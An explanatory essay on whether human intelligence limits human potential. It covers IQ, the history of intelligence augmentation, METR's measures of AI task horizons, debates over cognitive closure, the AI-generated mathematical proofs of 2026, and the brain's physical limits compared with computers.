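# Is Human-Level Intellect a Limit on Human Potential? Self-Improvement and Augmentation as Responses to AI

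## What does it mean to say that human potential is limited by human intellect?

Human augmentation is any means of extending what people can think or do, whether it changes the person (through genes, drugs or a brain implant) or gives them a better tool. Writing and schooling are old examples. The subject has become more urgent because AI systems now match skilled people at a growing range of mental work, and because several companies hope to build a superintelligence. Erler and Müller, in *AI as IA*, use the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". Some people respond by asking how to control such systems, or whether to build them at all. Others propose that people become more capable themselves.

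Arguments for self-improvement and augmentation often start from the idea that human intellect limits human potential. That idea can mean at least four things, and evidence for one may not support the others.

### Four claims about limits

The mildest version of the claim is that intellect limits what a single person can do. Nobody can read more than a small fraction of the research in even one science, keep more than a handful of items in mind at once, or study for much longer than a working life. These limits are real, but the engineer Douglas Engelbart argued in *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962), a research report for the US Air Force, that they are unlikely to be what holds people back today. He observed that the mind moves in small steps, each of which depends on earlier ones, while a complex problem demands a far bigger step than anyone can take. People solve complex problems anyway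 because their culture supplies ways of breaking them down. Engelbart sorted these into artifacts (including those that handle symbols), language, methods of work, and the training people need to use the other three. Someone with every native ability but none of this background could not drive through traffic or request a library book. He concluded that a person's effectiveness today has "little likelihood of being intelligence limited". On this view, people's tools and methods hold them back, and dozens of disciplines can go on improving these. Engelbart reached this judgment by analysis and had no measurements to support it.

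A stronger claim is that some ideas may be beyond any human brain, however much time, paper and training it has, just as calculus is beyond any dog. If this brain limit exists, Engelbart's remedies, such as better notation, will help only with ideas that somebody can eventually understand. Getting past the limit would take a changed brain or another kind of mind.

Civilization might also have a limit, some level of science, technology or wealth that people with present brains will never exceed. A limit on individual brains does not imply a limit on civilization, because engineers already rely on results they could not derive, and a society might run on machinery that none of its members fully understands. Civilization could also be limited for reasons other than intellect, since a shortage of energy, a war or bad institutions could stop people of any intelligence.

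The remaining claim is about human ability relative to AI, and it doesn't require human ability to have a ceiling. Human ability could rise forever while AI ability rose faster, until people had lost their jobs, their influence and perhaps their control over events. Elon Musk's case for brain implants rests on this kind of claim. As Erler and Müller summarize it, continuous progress in AI will make humans obsolete unless they radically augment themselves by merging with AI. Someone can accept that argument without having an opinion on whether human minds have absolute limits, or can believe that the brain limits human ability and still reject the argument because they expect AI progress to stall.

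Arguments in this area tend to slide from one claim to another. For example, a writer who begins with the growing number of scientific papers and concludes that we need a superintelligence has moved from a limit on individuals to a limit on civilization. That step requires the premise that teams, tools and the division of labor cannot overcome the individual limit.

### Intelligence and its measurement

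Proposals for augmentation usually state their targets in IQ points. Psychologists use "intelligence" for a general ability to reason, learn and solve unfamiliar problems. Their main evidence that this ability exists is that people who do well on one kind of mental test, such as vocabulary, tend to do well on quite different ones, such as puzzles with shapes. An IQ test combines several of these tests into one score. Test makers give it to a large sample of people and rescale the results so that the mean is 100 and the standard deviation, a measure of spread, is 15 points.

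IQ scores roughly follow a bell curve. About 68 percent of people score between 85 and 115, which is within one standard deviation of the mean. About one person in 44 scores above 130, one in 740 above 145, and one in 32,000 above 160.

An IQ is a rank expressed as a number. A score of 140 does not mean twice as much intelligence as a score of 70, and nobody knows whether the step from 145 to 160 adds as much ability as the step from 100 to 115. Some advocates of strong amplification, which means raising intelligence far beyond the usual human range, aim for seven standard deviations above the mean, an IQ of 205. On a bell curve, about one person in 780 billion would reach that score. That is several times the number of humans who have ever lived, so nobody can calibrate a test at that level. The figure is best read as the difference between an average person and someone at 115, applied seven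 times, and it does not establish what the resulting person could do.

Test scores predict scientific achievement. The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which tested American children at about age 13 and followed them for decades, found that even within the top one percent, higher scorers in mathematics went on to earn more science doctorates and patents. But the scores also miss a good deal. In the 1920s the psychologist Lewis Terman picked about 1,500 bright Californian children, most with IQs of 135 or more, for a lifelong study. His team tested William Shockley and Luis Alvarez and rejected both. Both later won the Nobel Prize in Physics, while none of the children in the study won a Nobel. When the psychologist Kyung Hee Kim pooled 21 studies in 2005, the average correlation between IQ and scores on creativity tests was weak, at about 0.17, although creativity tests are themselves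 a questionable measure of creativity. Original work also depends on persistence, a taste for the right problems and luck. An intervention could raise test scores and leave all of these unchanged, and coaching on test questions can even raise a score without much changing the underlying ability.

### Extending minds and building them

The idea of amplifying intelligence with machines is about as old as AI, and at first the two were hard to tell apart. In "Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier" (1956), the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby observed that machines already amplify muscle, since a crane operator supplies a little force and directs a great deal. He then argued that solving a problem largely consists of selecting the right answer from many possible ones. If a machine generates possibilities and discards those that fail a test, a person who chooses the test makes a small selection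 that controls a far larger one by the machine. *Intelligence augmentation* (1994), an annotated reading list, refers readers to the closing chapters of Ashby's *Introduction to Cybernetics* for the same idea under the name "amplification of selection". Ashby's essay appeared in a volume co-edited by John McCarthy, who had just coined the term "artificial intelligence".

The psychologist J. C. R. Licklider gave the person a more central role in "Man-Computer Symbiosis" (1960). He recorded his own working hours and found that about 85 percent of his "thinking" time went to preparing to think, by finding information, converting figures and plotting graphs. Computers could take over that work. Licklider did not expect the partnership between people and computers to last indefinitely, because machines might one day do the thinking without people. He guessed that it might last 10 years or 500.

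Engelbart's report, published two years later, describes an architect designing a building on a screen while a computer "clerk" redraws the view, looks up catalog data and calculates that early sun on midsummer mornings will glare off one window onto the road. Engelbart wanted to improve the whole system of a trained person together with their artifacts, language and methods. He proposed that researchers pursue the quickest gains first and use their increased effectiveness to make further ones, so he chose computer programming as the first kind of work to augment.

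Whether the architect has become smarter depends partly on how we define the term. Erler and Müller distinguish an enhancement, which alters how a person functions, from a mere tool. A calculator gives its user the right product without changing the user's own mathematical ability. They use "intellectual augmentation" for both, and the broad sense of augmentation used here also covers both.

Engelbart worked on one side of Stanford University, and McCarthy founded a laboratory on the other to build a machine with all the capabilities of a human. The Pentagon paid for both. The journalist John Markoff tells this story in *Two computer scientists, two visions* (2024) as a split between extending the human mind and replacing it, but he complicates this split by noting that a tool that makes each person more powerful leads to a world that needs fewer people.

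The most consequential argument on the machine-building side came from the statistician I. J. Good in 1965. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design a better machine than people can, and that machine could design a better one still. Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?* retells the argument and its conclusion, an "intelligence explosion". This is Engelbart's loop, in which gains feed further gains, except that machines make the improvements without people.

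Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, brought the two lines back together in 1993. In "The Coming Technological Singularity", Vinge predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. One route was to amplify human intelligence, either through very close links between people and computers or through biology. Vinge thought this would probably be easier than pure AI, since people already embody solutions to the hardest problems. Vinge also wrote that a person with a doctorate and a decent workstation could probably get the maximum score on any written intelligence test in existence.

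### Where AI stands at the end of 2026

Pure AI has been the faster route so far. AI systems have proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, and they carry out long programming jobs on their own. The most detailed measure of such autonomous work is the time horizon, from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems.

METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that it pays skilled professionals to attempt a large set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and measures a task's length as the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. It then runs an AI agent on each task six times and fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped line that gives the agent's chance of success at each task length. The 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which that chance is one half. It measures how hard a task the agent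 can do rather than how long the agent can keep working, and agents usually finish a task several times faster than a person. An agent's success does not drop off sharply at its horizon. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

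*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, by researchers at METR, introduced the measure and found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months, which raises yearly growth in the horizon from a little over threefold to about tenfold. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report by the news site The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

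The growth rate of AI time horizons is more certain than their level. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, but the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times contain a systematic error as large as the variation between people.

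A bigger doubt is whether tidy tasks with checkable answers represent real work. In November METR also had models design AI evaluations for its own research. According to Faisal, METR's staff found none of the designs good enough to use, although the best model had reached the borderline on a task where every model had been clearly below it a year earlier. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that agents inside the company completed an estimated 46 percent of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam asks for 80 percent reliability instead and finds that AI meets that standard on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Estimates extrapolated from METR's chart are 33 and 41 times higher, respectively.

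Some of that gap comes from how METR measures human speed. It times capable people who are new to the task, and Naam accepts that an expert in the particular field might be as much as ten times faster. If real work followed METR's doubling rate, a 41-fold gap would amount to a delay of about 19 months. Naam denies that real work follows that rate, and finds that the horizon for OpenAI's real tasks grew much more slowly from June to October than the chart predicts. For anyone worried about falling behind AI, this dispute over the growth rate matters more than the one over today's level.

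### Three aims for augmentation

Advocates of augmentation want it for different purposes, and each purpose sets a different test.

The best-known aim of augmentation is to keep pace with AI, in the hope that augmented people will remain a match for AI systems in work, science and power. It therefore addresses the relative claim. To succeed, a method must keep raising human ability about as fast as AI improves, because a single gain, however large, would only delay falling behind. On METR's trend, a one-off tenfold gain in what people could do would match about a year of AI progress. Implants that connect people to AI might avoid this problem by letting human ability grow along with AI's. Musk hopes Neuralink, the company he founded in 2016, will make this possible. Markoff calls it naive to assume that only the person would control the machine, since such a close connection could also let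 the machine control the person.

A narrower purpose is to make AI safe by producing researchers able enough to solve alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue goals that people would endorse. A few hundred such researchers might be enough, and they would not have to outthink every later AI, as long as they finished before the AI systems that depend on their work arrived.

The most ambitious purpose of augmentation is to provide an alternative to superintelligence. Humanity would keep AI below some level of capability and rely on enhanced people for the science and medicine that others expect from superintelligence. AI's speed is not by itself an objection to this plan, because the plan assumes that people choose not to use that speed. The plan fails if the restraint on AI breaks down before augmentation has had time to work, or if the enhanced people are themselves dangerous.

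A method can be too slow to keep up with AI and still be worth having for another purpose. A child born from a genetically selected embryo needs about two decades to grow up, while AI systems improve every few months. But if governments held AI back for thirty years, that child could grow up in time to work on alignment or to be part of the alternative to AI. AI assistants have nearly the opposite strengths and weaknesses. They improve with every new model, so their users benefit as AI advances, but they can hardly replace AI development when they depend on it for each improvement.

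## Are there ideas that no human could understand?

The physicist David Deutsch, a founder of the theory of quantum computing, argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that people can understand anything that any mind could, so a superintelligence would at most think the same kinds of thoughts faster. The philosopher Colin McGinn and the linguist Noam Chomsky think that the human brain, like any other animal's, must be unable to understand some things. Time and tools can in principle take people as far as any AI will go if Deutsch is right, but not if McGinn and Chomsky are.

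### Deutsch's argument from universality

The argument starts with a simple machine that Alan Turing described in 1936. Given the right program and enough memory and time, it can carry out any computation that any other computer can. A laptop and a supercomputer can therefore perform the same computations and differ only in speed and storage. Deutsch extended the idea to physics, arguing that a universal computer could simulate any finite physical object to any desired accuracy. Brains are physical objects, so no alien or artificial brain can compute anything that a universal computer can't. A person with enough pencils and paper can also work through any program by hand, which makes people universal in Turing's sense.

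In an interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Deutsch called this the hardware half of the case. The software half concerns explanations. In his view, an animal has a fixed stock of behaviors and ways of learning, while people can guess at explanations for any subject, including their own methods of thinking, then criticize the guesses and keep those that survive. He compares this ability to a good number system. Tally marks and Roman numerals become unworkable as numbers grow, but ten digits and a rule about their position can represent any number. He argues that a mind either has the open-ended ability to explain or lacks it, and that there is no higher level.

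That leaves speed and memory as the only advantages a greater mind could have. The astrophysicist Martin Rees suggested that parts of reality may be beyond human brains, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee. *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, quotes Deutsch's reply that if Rees means speed and memory, computers can supply them, as pencil and paper have for centuries. Deutsch adds in the book that if Rees means something else, Rees is claiming that part of the world has no explanation, which is an appeal to the supernatural.

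The hardware half of the argument is the stronger one, but it doesn't prove much about understanding. Suppose a patient clerk executes the printed program of a superintelligent mind by hand and eventually writes down a correct theory of consciousness. The clerk has computed everything the mind computed but may have understood none of it. John Searle's "Chinese room" of 1980, in which a man answers questions in Chinese by following rules for symbols he can't read, makes a similar point. Commenters on *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* add that nobody can wipe a brain and load a new program into it, and that because memory is finite, some theories are too large to be within reach at all.

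So the argument depends mostly on its software half. Deutsch supports that half with the success of science so far and the charge of supernaturalism. The charge has a gap, because a fact that a larger mind could explain and people could not would still have a natural explanation. Deutsch could answer that people would add speed and memory until they understood it too, but he would then be arguing for augmentation and conceding that the unaided brain has a limit.

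### The case for closed minds

McGinn named this limit *cognitive closure* in "Can We Solve the Mind-Body Problem?" (1989). A type of mind is cognitively closed to a property or theory if its ways of forming concepts cannot be extended to grasp it. A monkey, for example, may be able to grasp something that a rat cannot. A property that is closed to some minds is still as real and natural as any other, so cognitive closure does not imply anything supernatural.

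McGinn's main example is consciousness. He assumes that some property of the brain produces it, and asks how people could find that property. Introspection reveals experiences but no brain tissue. Perception, even with instruments, reveals matter arranged in space, and no arrangement of matter looks like a feeling. Scientists also infer things they can't perceive, but McGinn argues that explaining observations of matter only requires inferring more physical properties. He concludes that the explanation exists but people can't reach it.

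His argument about inference looks weakest. Physicists have developed concepts far removed from anything they can perceive, such as curved spacetime and quantum states, and researchers on consciousness use people's reports of their experiences as data alongside brain scans. Nobody has solved the problem since 1989, but we would expect that even if it were solvable but very hard.

Chomsky's argument is more general. In the 1970s he divided open questions into *problems*, which human minds are equipped to solve, and *mysteries*, which they are not. Children learn a grammar from scanty, messy evidence, and he argued that they can because their brains favor grammars of a certain kind. The same bias would stop them from learning a language of a radically different design. Chomsky suggests that people's capacity for science works similarly. People can get from a few observations to a rich theory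 because they consider few theories, and they get stuck when the true theory is not one of those few. Removing the bias would not help, since a mind without one would learn nothing.

Researchers in machine learning accept that every learner needs a bias. Hall (2007) observes in *Self-improving AI* that individuals often have the wrong bias and never escape it, while a scientific community can try many and keep one that fits. For example, Isaac Newton's contemporaries found it absurd that gravity could act across empty space, but later physicists took it for granted. Chomsky, however, argues that scientists gave up on making the world intelligible and settled for intelligible theories of it. By the first standard, people may understand rather little of physics, and it's hard to see why an AI should do better.

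Neither McGinn nor Chomsky has identified a specific truth and shown that humans can't grasp it. It may be impossible to do this by argument alone, because showing that a particular theory is both true and beyond us would apparently require understanding it.

### The analogy with animals

Rats can learn complicated mazes, but Chomsky's standard example of one they can't learn is a maze in which the right turns come at the prime numbers. One of the best-studied animals in arithmetic is Ai, a chimpanzee in Kyoto. Tetsuro Matsuzawa and colleagues taught her to match the numerals up to nine to sets of objects, and each new numeral took her about as much training as the last. Children also learn their first three or four number words slowly, but at around age four they realize that each further word means one more, which gives them the whole endless series. A chimpanzee that learned as Ai did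 could keep adding numerals without ever realizing that there is no last number.

This counts against the view that minds differ only in speed. But it doesn't show that people are in the chimpanzee's position, because Deutsch can reply that the child's realization is the kind of leap that makes people universal. People can also lack an idea that they are able to learn. An observer who watched humans 20,000 years ago might well have concluded that they could never learn calculus, yet people with nearly the same brains now learn it at school.

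The philosopher Daniel Dennett pointed out another difference. A monkey can't understand a question about electrons, let alone the answer, while people can state the questions that McGinn thinks they can't answer. This is reassuring only about questions people can ask. A better test would be to have a mind that already uses an idea try to teach it to us, but until recently nobody had such a teacher.

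### Building an equal and improving without limit

Hall shows that people who can build an AI as capable as themselves can't necessarily follow wherever it leads. That AI could build another equal, which could build another, and the chain could go on forever at the same level. Hall uses "universality" for the more demanding ability to improve oneself without limit. He also sets speed aside, because human-level software running a thousand times faster than a person could read a book in a second, but if it had a ceiling, it would reach the same one sooner.

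Hall's evidence against universality includes chimpanzees, which will never build even a chimp-level AI no matter how long they try, and early programs such as Douglas Lenat's AM and Eurisko, which made promising discoveries but then stalled. His evidence for universality includes evolution, which continued past single cells when it might have been expected to stop there. He gives most weight to science as a community, which has shown no sign of an upper bound even though individual scientists learn slowly, forget and die. Since people who could build one human-level AI could build a community of them, Hall concludes that universality is possible and that science already has it, though the average individual may fall just short.

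Hall puts the individual threshold at an IQ of about 140, because he says research scientists need that much and about 1 percent of people become scientists or engineers. That fits poorly with the bell curve, on which only about one person in 260 scores above 140, and the future Nobel laureates whom Terman's study rejected are a reason to distrust any such cutoff. Hall's claim about science as a whole also extrapolates from only a few centuries. Still, his distinction between a person and a community matters a great deal once an argument becomes very long.

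### A proof too long to read

Someone who read a trillion-step proof at one step a second, without sleeping, would need about 31,700 years to finish. Deutsch can fairly call this a limit of speed, but it also limits what that reader can understand, because they would die with more than 99 percent of the proof unread. A computer could check the steps quickly, but the check would show only that they were valid. Something similar happened in 2016, when Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used a supercomputer to settle a puzzle about coloring whole numbers with a 200-terabyte proof. The proof establishes that a certain coloring becomes impossible at 7,825, but nobody has a satisfying explanation of why it fails there.

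A shorter explanation sometimes removes the limit. Adding the numbers from 1 to a trillion one at a time takes about a trillion steps. But the first and last numbers add up to a trillion and one, as do the second and the second-to-last, and there are half a trillion such pairs, so one multiplication gives the total of 500,000,000,000,500,000,000,000. New concepts shorten explanations on a larger scale by turning a long argument into a single step that later readers can reuse.

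A short explanation may not exist. In any consistent formal system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic, no computable formula based on a theorem's length can give an upper limit on the length of its shortest proof. If one could, a computer could decide whether any statement was provable by trying every proof up to that limit, but results from the 1930s by Turing and Alonzo Church rule this out. Some fairly short theorems therefore have no proof within the system that a person could read in a lifetime.

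In formal systems of mathematics, some theorems have no proof short enough for a person to read. This is the closest thing to a demonstration that some truths are out of human reach, but people can sometimes show that such a theorem is true by reasoning about the system from outside. One example is a sentence that amounts to "this sentence has no proof in this system shorter than a trillion steps". If it had such a proof, the system would have proved something false. So the sentence is true, provided the system proves only truths, and this argument takes only a few lines. Kurt Gödel noted in 1936 that moving to a stronger system can shorten some proofs enormously. But the stronger system also has theorems whose shortest proofs are unreadably long, and so would any system an AI used. Nobody knows how many of the theorems people care about have only proofs that long.

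A million readers dividing the work could get through the trillion steps in 12 days, but each would know only a millionth of the argument. Mathematicians already face a mild version of this problem. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind cites the classification of finite simple groups, the building blocks of symmetry, whose proof runs to thousands of pages and is too much for any one mathematician to fully absorb. People can share that work because the proof divides into theorems that others can state and use without rereading the details. If a trillion-step proof had no such divisions, the million readers would have no useful results to share with each other.

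### How well have mathematicians absorbed AI's proofs?

The AI proofs of 2026 come close to the missing experiment with a teacher. They also forced mathematicians to say what they want from a proof. On September 11, three days after OpenAI announced its solution of the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, issued a declaration titled *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). They called solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for the real goal of conceptual understanding, and warned that mass-producing true-or-false answers could destroy the conditions in which new ideas develop. Terence Tao, one of the signatories, posted the declaration on his blog, and within a week it had over 7,000 signatures. Nguyen agreed about the goal but predicted that the objections would seem weaker over time, since the standards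 for understanding and proof have always changed and it may simply "take a village" to interpret what an AI produces.

*Mathematics in the age of AI* (Tao, 2026) divides the path from problem to understanding into five stages: finding a proof, verifying it, explaining it clearly, getting other mathematicians to digest and accept it, and putting it into textbooks in its best form. Tao would treat a proof that no human can explain as incomplete, even if a computer has verified it.

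By that measure, the most famous result of the year still falls far short. On November 20, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, which he had found with the company's AI model Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines in 175,187 files, all written in Lean, a language that lets software check every logical step (*An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis*, 2026). Specialists confirmed the next day that the code proves the right statement (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*). Alpöge himself did not understand all of it, and he warned that his summary of the parts Claude had worked out "might make zero sense" (Hindustan Times, *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*). Kevin Buzzard, who helped to verify the result, said mathematicians knew the proof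 was correct but "just don't know what the proof is" (Hindustan Times, *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*).

At one line a second, 17 million lines would take almost 200 days to read without a break. Five days after the release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, published a version of about 76,000 lines, which would take 21 hours. *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that they also made a version of about 300,000 lines that is easier to follow. The original length was evidently a poor guide to the difficulty of the ideas. (So was Alpöge's statement that a written version ran to more than 250,000 pages, which he later called a joke.)

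People have also begun to understand the ideas. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* describes an analysis by Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo that explains the core argument in 15 steps. The argument connects the primes to elliptic curves and theta functions, which number theorists have studied for generations. One central idea is to construct objects that must be highly divisible but can't be very large. These requirements conflict because a whole number other than zero is never smaller than its divisors. Full expositions of 1,687 and 1,155 pages also exist, but AI did much of the writing and no one has completed an independent human review. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whom Torres cites, expects that distilling the ideas will take years.

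Mathematicians have made more progress with some of the other proofs. In October OpenAI proved a weaker result, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, and released a 199-page AI-written paper with it. The Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating told Hindustan Times that researchers who analysed the proof found many familiar ideas, which people had perhaps lacked the courage, foresight or "mental capacity" to combine. If so, people can understand some arguments that they are unable to find themselves.

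Human authors seem to speed this up a good deal. In September, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University released AI-assisted proofs that some equations of fluid flow can break down. After Buckmaster explained the key ideas by phone, Tao (2026) could summarize the strategy in a short post. The strategy adds ever finer ripples to the flow, and the larger motions amplify each ripple until it dominates. Tao's *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) ranks three new AI-assisted proofs by how "digested" they were, with a human-readable paper on fluids first and Alpöge's Lean-only proof last.

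All of this suggests that poor explanation is a bigger obstacle at present than the human brain. Cohn (2026), in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, finds current models much better at solving problems than at communicating the solutions, which are often cryptic and needlessly complicated. He adds that humans can cause the same problem. Shinichi Mochizuki's purported proof of the abc conjecture has had little impact because other mathematicians have not been able to fully understand it. A readable text can also mislead. Torres describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen which shows that OpenAI's written Navier–Stokes proof does not correspond to the Lean proof released with it. A person could therefore study the text without learning the argument that the computer checked. But AI can also help people understand ideas. Baker (2026), in *Some late-night thoughts on AI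 and the future of research in mathematics*, says he has used it to understand ideas that interest him, and chess grandmasters have learned new concepts from a game-playing AI.

So far, nobody has found an idea in these proofs that experts studied properly and still could not grasp. This is a weak test of closure, because Claude learned its mathematics from human writing and the Lean proofs build on definitions that people chose. An AI that developed its own concepts over many generations might be much harder to follow.

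The volume of results may become a problem sooner. Torres notes that OpenAI released 377 results in October, most of them from a single prompt. A seminar that spent a month on each would need 31 years to cover them all. A hundred seminars would need about four months, if a hundred groups had the right expertise and OpenAI released nothing more meanwhile. The Erdős problems website, which collects open questions, already has dozens of AI-generated proofs. Tao reports that for many of them, no expert has volunteered to check the work.

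## How much room is there above the human brain?

Deutsch argues that people can understand anything, but he allows that other minds could be faster and have more memory. How far such a mind would outperform people depends on how much the brain's physical limits restrict human thought, and on what extra speed and memory would achieve.

### The brain compared with a computer

An adult brain runs on about 20 watts, or roughly 400 kilocalories a day. That is about four bananas, which was a heavy burden for people who often went hungry but is trivial for most people now. A high-end AI chip draws 700 watts or more, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects superintelligence to cause human extinction, accepts in *The Problem* that computers are far less energy efficient than brains. But a computer's power supply isn't limited by what one body can digest, and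 a 100-megawatt data center uses as much power as five million brains.

Birth limits the size of the brain. A baby's head has to fit through its mother's pelvis, and MIRI notes that a much wider birth canal would get in the way of walking upright. The limit on adult brain size is partly indirect, because a newborn's brain is less than a third of its adult size. Caesarean sections have also loosened the limit. By contrast, an AI company that wants ten times the computing power can sometimes connect ten times as many chips.

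Brain signals are slow compared with electronic ones. Neurons rarely fire more than a few hundred times a second, and MIRI estimates that transistors can switch at least ten million times faster. That figure exaggerates the gap in thinking speed, since a neuron combines thousands of inputs each time it fires and a transistor does far less. Axons, the fibers that carry signals between neurons, transmit at about 120 meters a second at best, while light in an optical cable travels at about 200 million. Bostrom calculates in *Superintelligence* (2014) that if any two parts of a brain must be able to exchange a signal and a reply within 10 milliseconds, the brain can be at most about 60 centimeters across, whereas an electronic system could be as big as a dwarf planet. Human brains are well below 60 centimeters, but most of their axons are also far slower than the fastest ones, which lowers the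 limit.

Larger brains also need more wiring. In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* (2024), Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who writes as TsviBT and advocates strong amplification, points out that white matter, the brain's long-range wiring, takes up about a tenth of a rodent's brain and about half of a human's. If a brain simply grew on the same plan, much of its new volume would therefore go to connections. He guesses that metal wires or optical fibers would use about as much energy as axons but would be faster, carry more and take up less space, though he says the comparison needs better research.

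Working memory may be the limit that people notice most. Psychologists usually put it at about four items, which is why most people can't multiply 487 by 926 without paper. Some language models can take in a million tokens (words or pieces of words) at once, more than all of *War and Peace*, although they use details from very long texts less reliably. Paper closes part of the gap, but it helps less when someone has to see how twenty things fit together, because they can still hold only a few in mind at a time.

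Bostrom's list of machine advantages also includes some with no counterpart in biology. An engineer can copy a program thousands of times, reverse a change that made it worse, and give every copy what one copy has learned. Training a surgeon takes more than a decade, and the training must be repeated for each new surgeon. These advantages would matter even if a machine thought no faster or better than a person.

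### Ten bits a second

The brain as a whole puts out far less information than its parts can carry. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) estimate that human behavior produces about 10 bits a second, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with even odds. An expert typist, for example, types 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit of new information, so the typist produces about 10 bits a second. Typists slow down sharply when the letters are random.

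Finger speed doesn't seem to be the bottleneck, since rates are similarly low when people are only memorizing. In blindfolded speedcubing, competitors memorize a Rubik's cube before solving it. The cube has about 43 quintillion arrangements, so identifying one takes about 65 bits. One record holder memorized the arrangement in about 5.5 seconds, or 12 bits a second. A champion who memorized a shuffled deck of cards in under 13 seconds took in about 18 bits a second. Rates in Zheng and Meister's table range from about 5 bits a second for memorizing binary digits to as many as 50 for recognizing objects. One measurement of speech gives 39 bits a second and another gives 13, so the figure of 10 bits a second is only an order-of-magnitude estimate.

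Even 50 bits a second would be tiny beside what the senses take in. The six million color-sensitive cells in one eye can pass on about 1.6 billion bits a second, over 100 million times as much as the typist uses. At 10 bits a second, a person who never slept would absorb about 3 gigabytes in 80 years. Zheng and Meister put the capacity of the brain's synapses, the connections between neurons, at up to 50 terabytes, so storage is not the limit. Meta trained its Llama 3 model in 2024 on about 15 trillion tokens of text, which at one bit per character is roughly 2,400 human lifetimes of input. People learn well from little data by comparison, since they learn to talk and reason from one lifetime of input or less.

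The estimate deliberately counts only differences that change the outcome of a task. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains in a discussion of brain implants that this includes which key someone hits but not how hard. The estimate also excludes activities such as dancing, which have no correct answer to measure against. People might also absorb much more information without being aware of it. Zheng and Meister reply with an experiment in which kittens grew up surrounded by vertical stripes. The kittens' brains adapted, but the change amounted to learning that most lines are near vertical, which is worth about two bits. This is a fair answer for the general look of a scene, but it is less convincing for skills such as riding a bicycle or speaking with a local accent.

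Matt Angle heads the implant company Paradromics, so he has a stake in the question. He accepts that there is a bottleneck but puts it at under 50 bits a second, a figure that appears in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*. A fivefold difference hardly affects the puzzle, because the gap is a factor of 100 million.

The number also doesn't measure intelligence, which is a bigger problem for using it in this debate. Choosing one of 32 legal chess moves takes 5 bits, whether the player is a beginner or the world champion. The bits record which move the player made, not the quality of the thinking behind it. So the number describes a limit on how fast a person can take in facts or give orders, but we can infer little from it about how good their ideas could be.

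Zheng and Meister's more telling observation is that people think about one thing at a time. Even chess grandmasters examine possible lines of play one after another, although a player who could examine a hundred at once would have an enormous advantage. The limits of individual neurons don't explain this, since a single neuron in the cortex can transmit about 10 bits a second. One explanation Zheng and Meister discuss is that human thought may have inherited this limit from early nervous systems, which steered animals toward food, and an animal can only go one way at a time. If that's right, a mind with a different design could follow thousands of lines of thought at once.

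### Why evolution has not made people smarter

If better brains are possible, why don't people already have them? Advocates of enhancement call the usual reply *Algernon's law*, after Daniel Keyes's story "Flowers for Algernon", in which an operation makes a mouse and then a man brilliant for a short time. In Benson-Tilsen's version, if evolution could have made some change to the human brain and didn't, the change must be neutral or harmful to reproduction. So if intelligence helps people to reproduce, any easy way of increasing it must have a hidden drawback. The law gives a good reason to distrust a pill that is supposed to increase intelligence greatly, because mutations produce the same kind of small changes in brain chemistry all the time.

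Bostrom and the neuroscientist Anders Sandberg turned this into a practical test in "The Wisdom of Nature" (2009). Anyone who proposes an enhancement should explain why people have not already evolved it, and the paper describes three kinds of good explanation. First, the trade-offs may have changed. A brain that burned an extra 400 kilocalories a day could have killed its owner in a famine, but few people in rich countries would notice the extra food they needed. Second, evolution may have been unable to produce the enhancement. It works by small steps that must each be useful, and no such series of steps leads to a copper wire or a radio. Third, people may value different things from those evolution selects for. Evolution favors whatever leaves the most descendants, but a person might happily have fewer children in exchange for a better mind.

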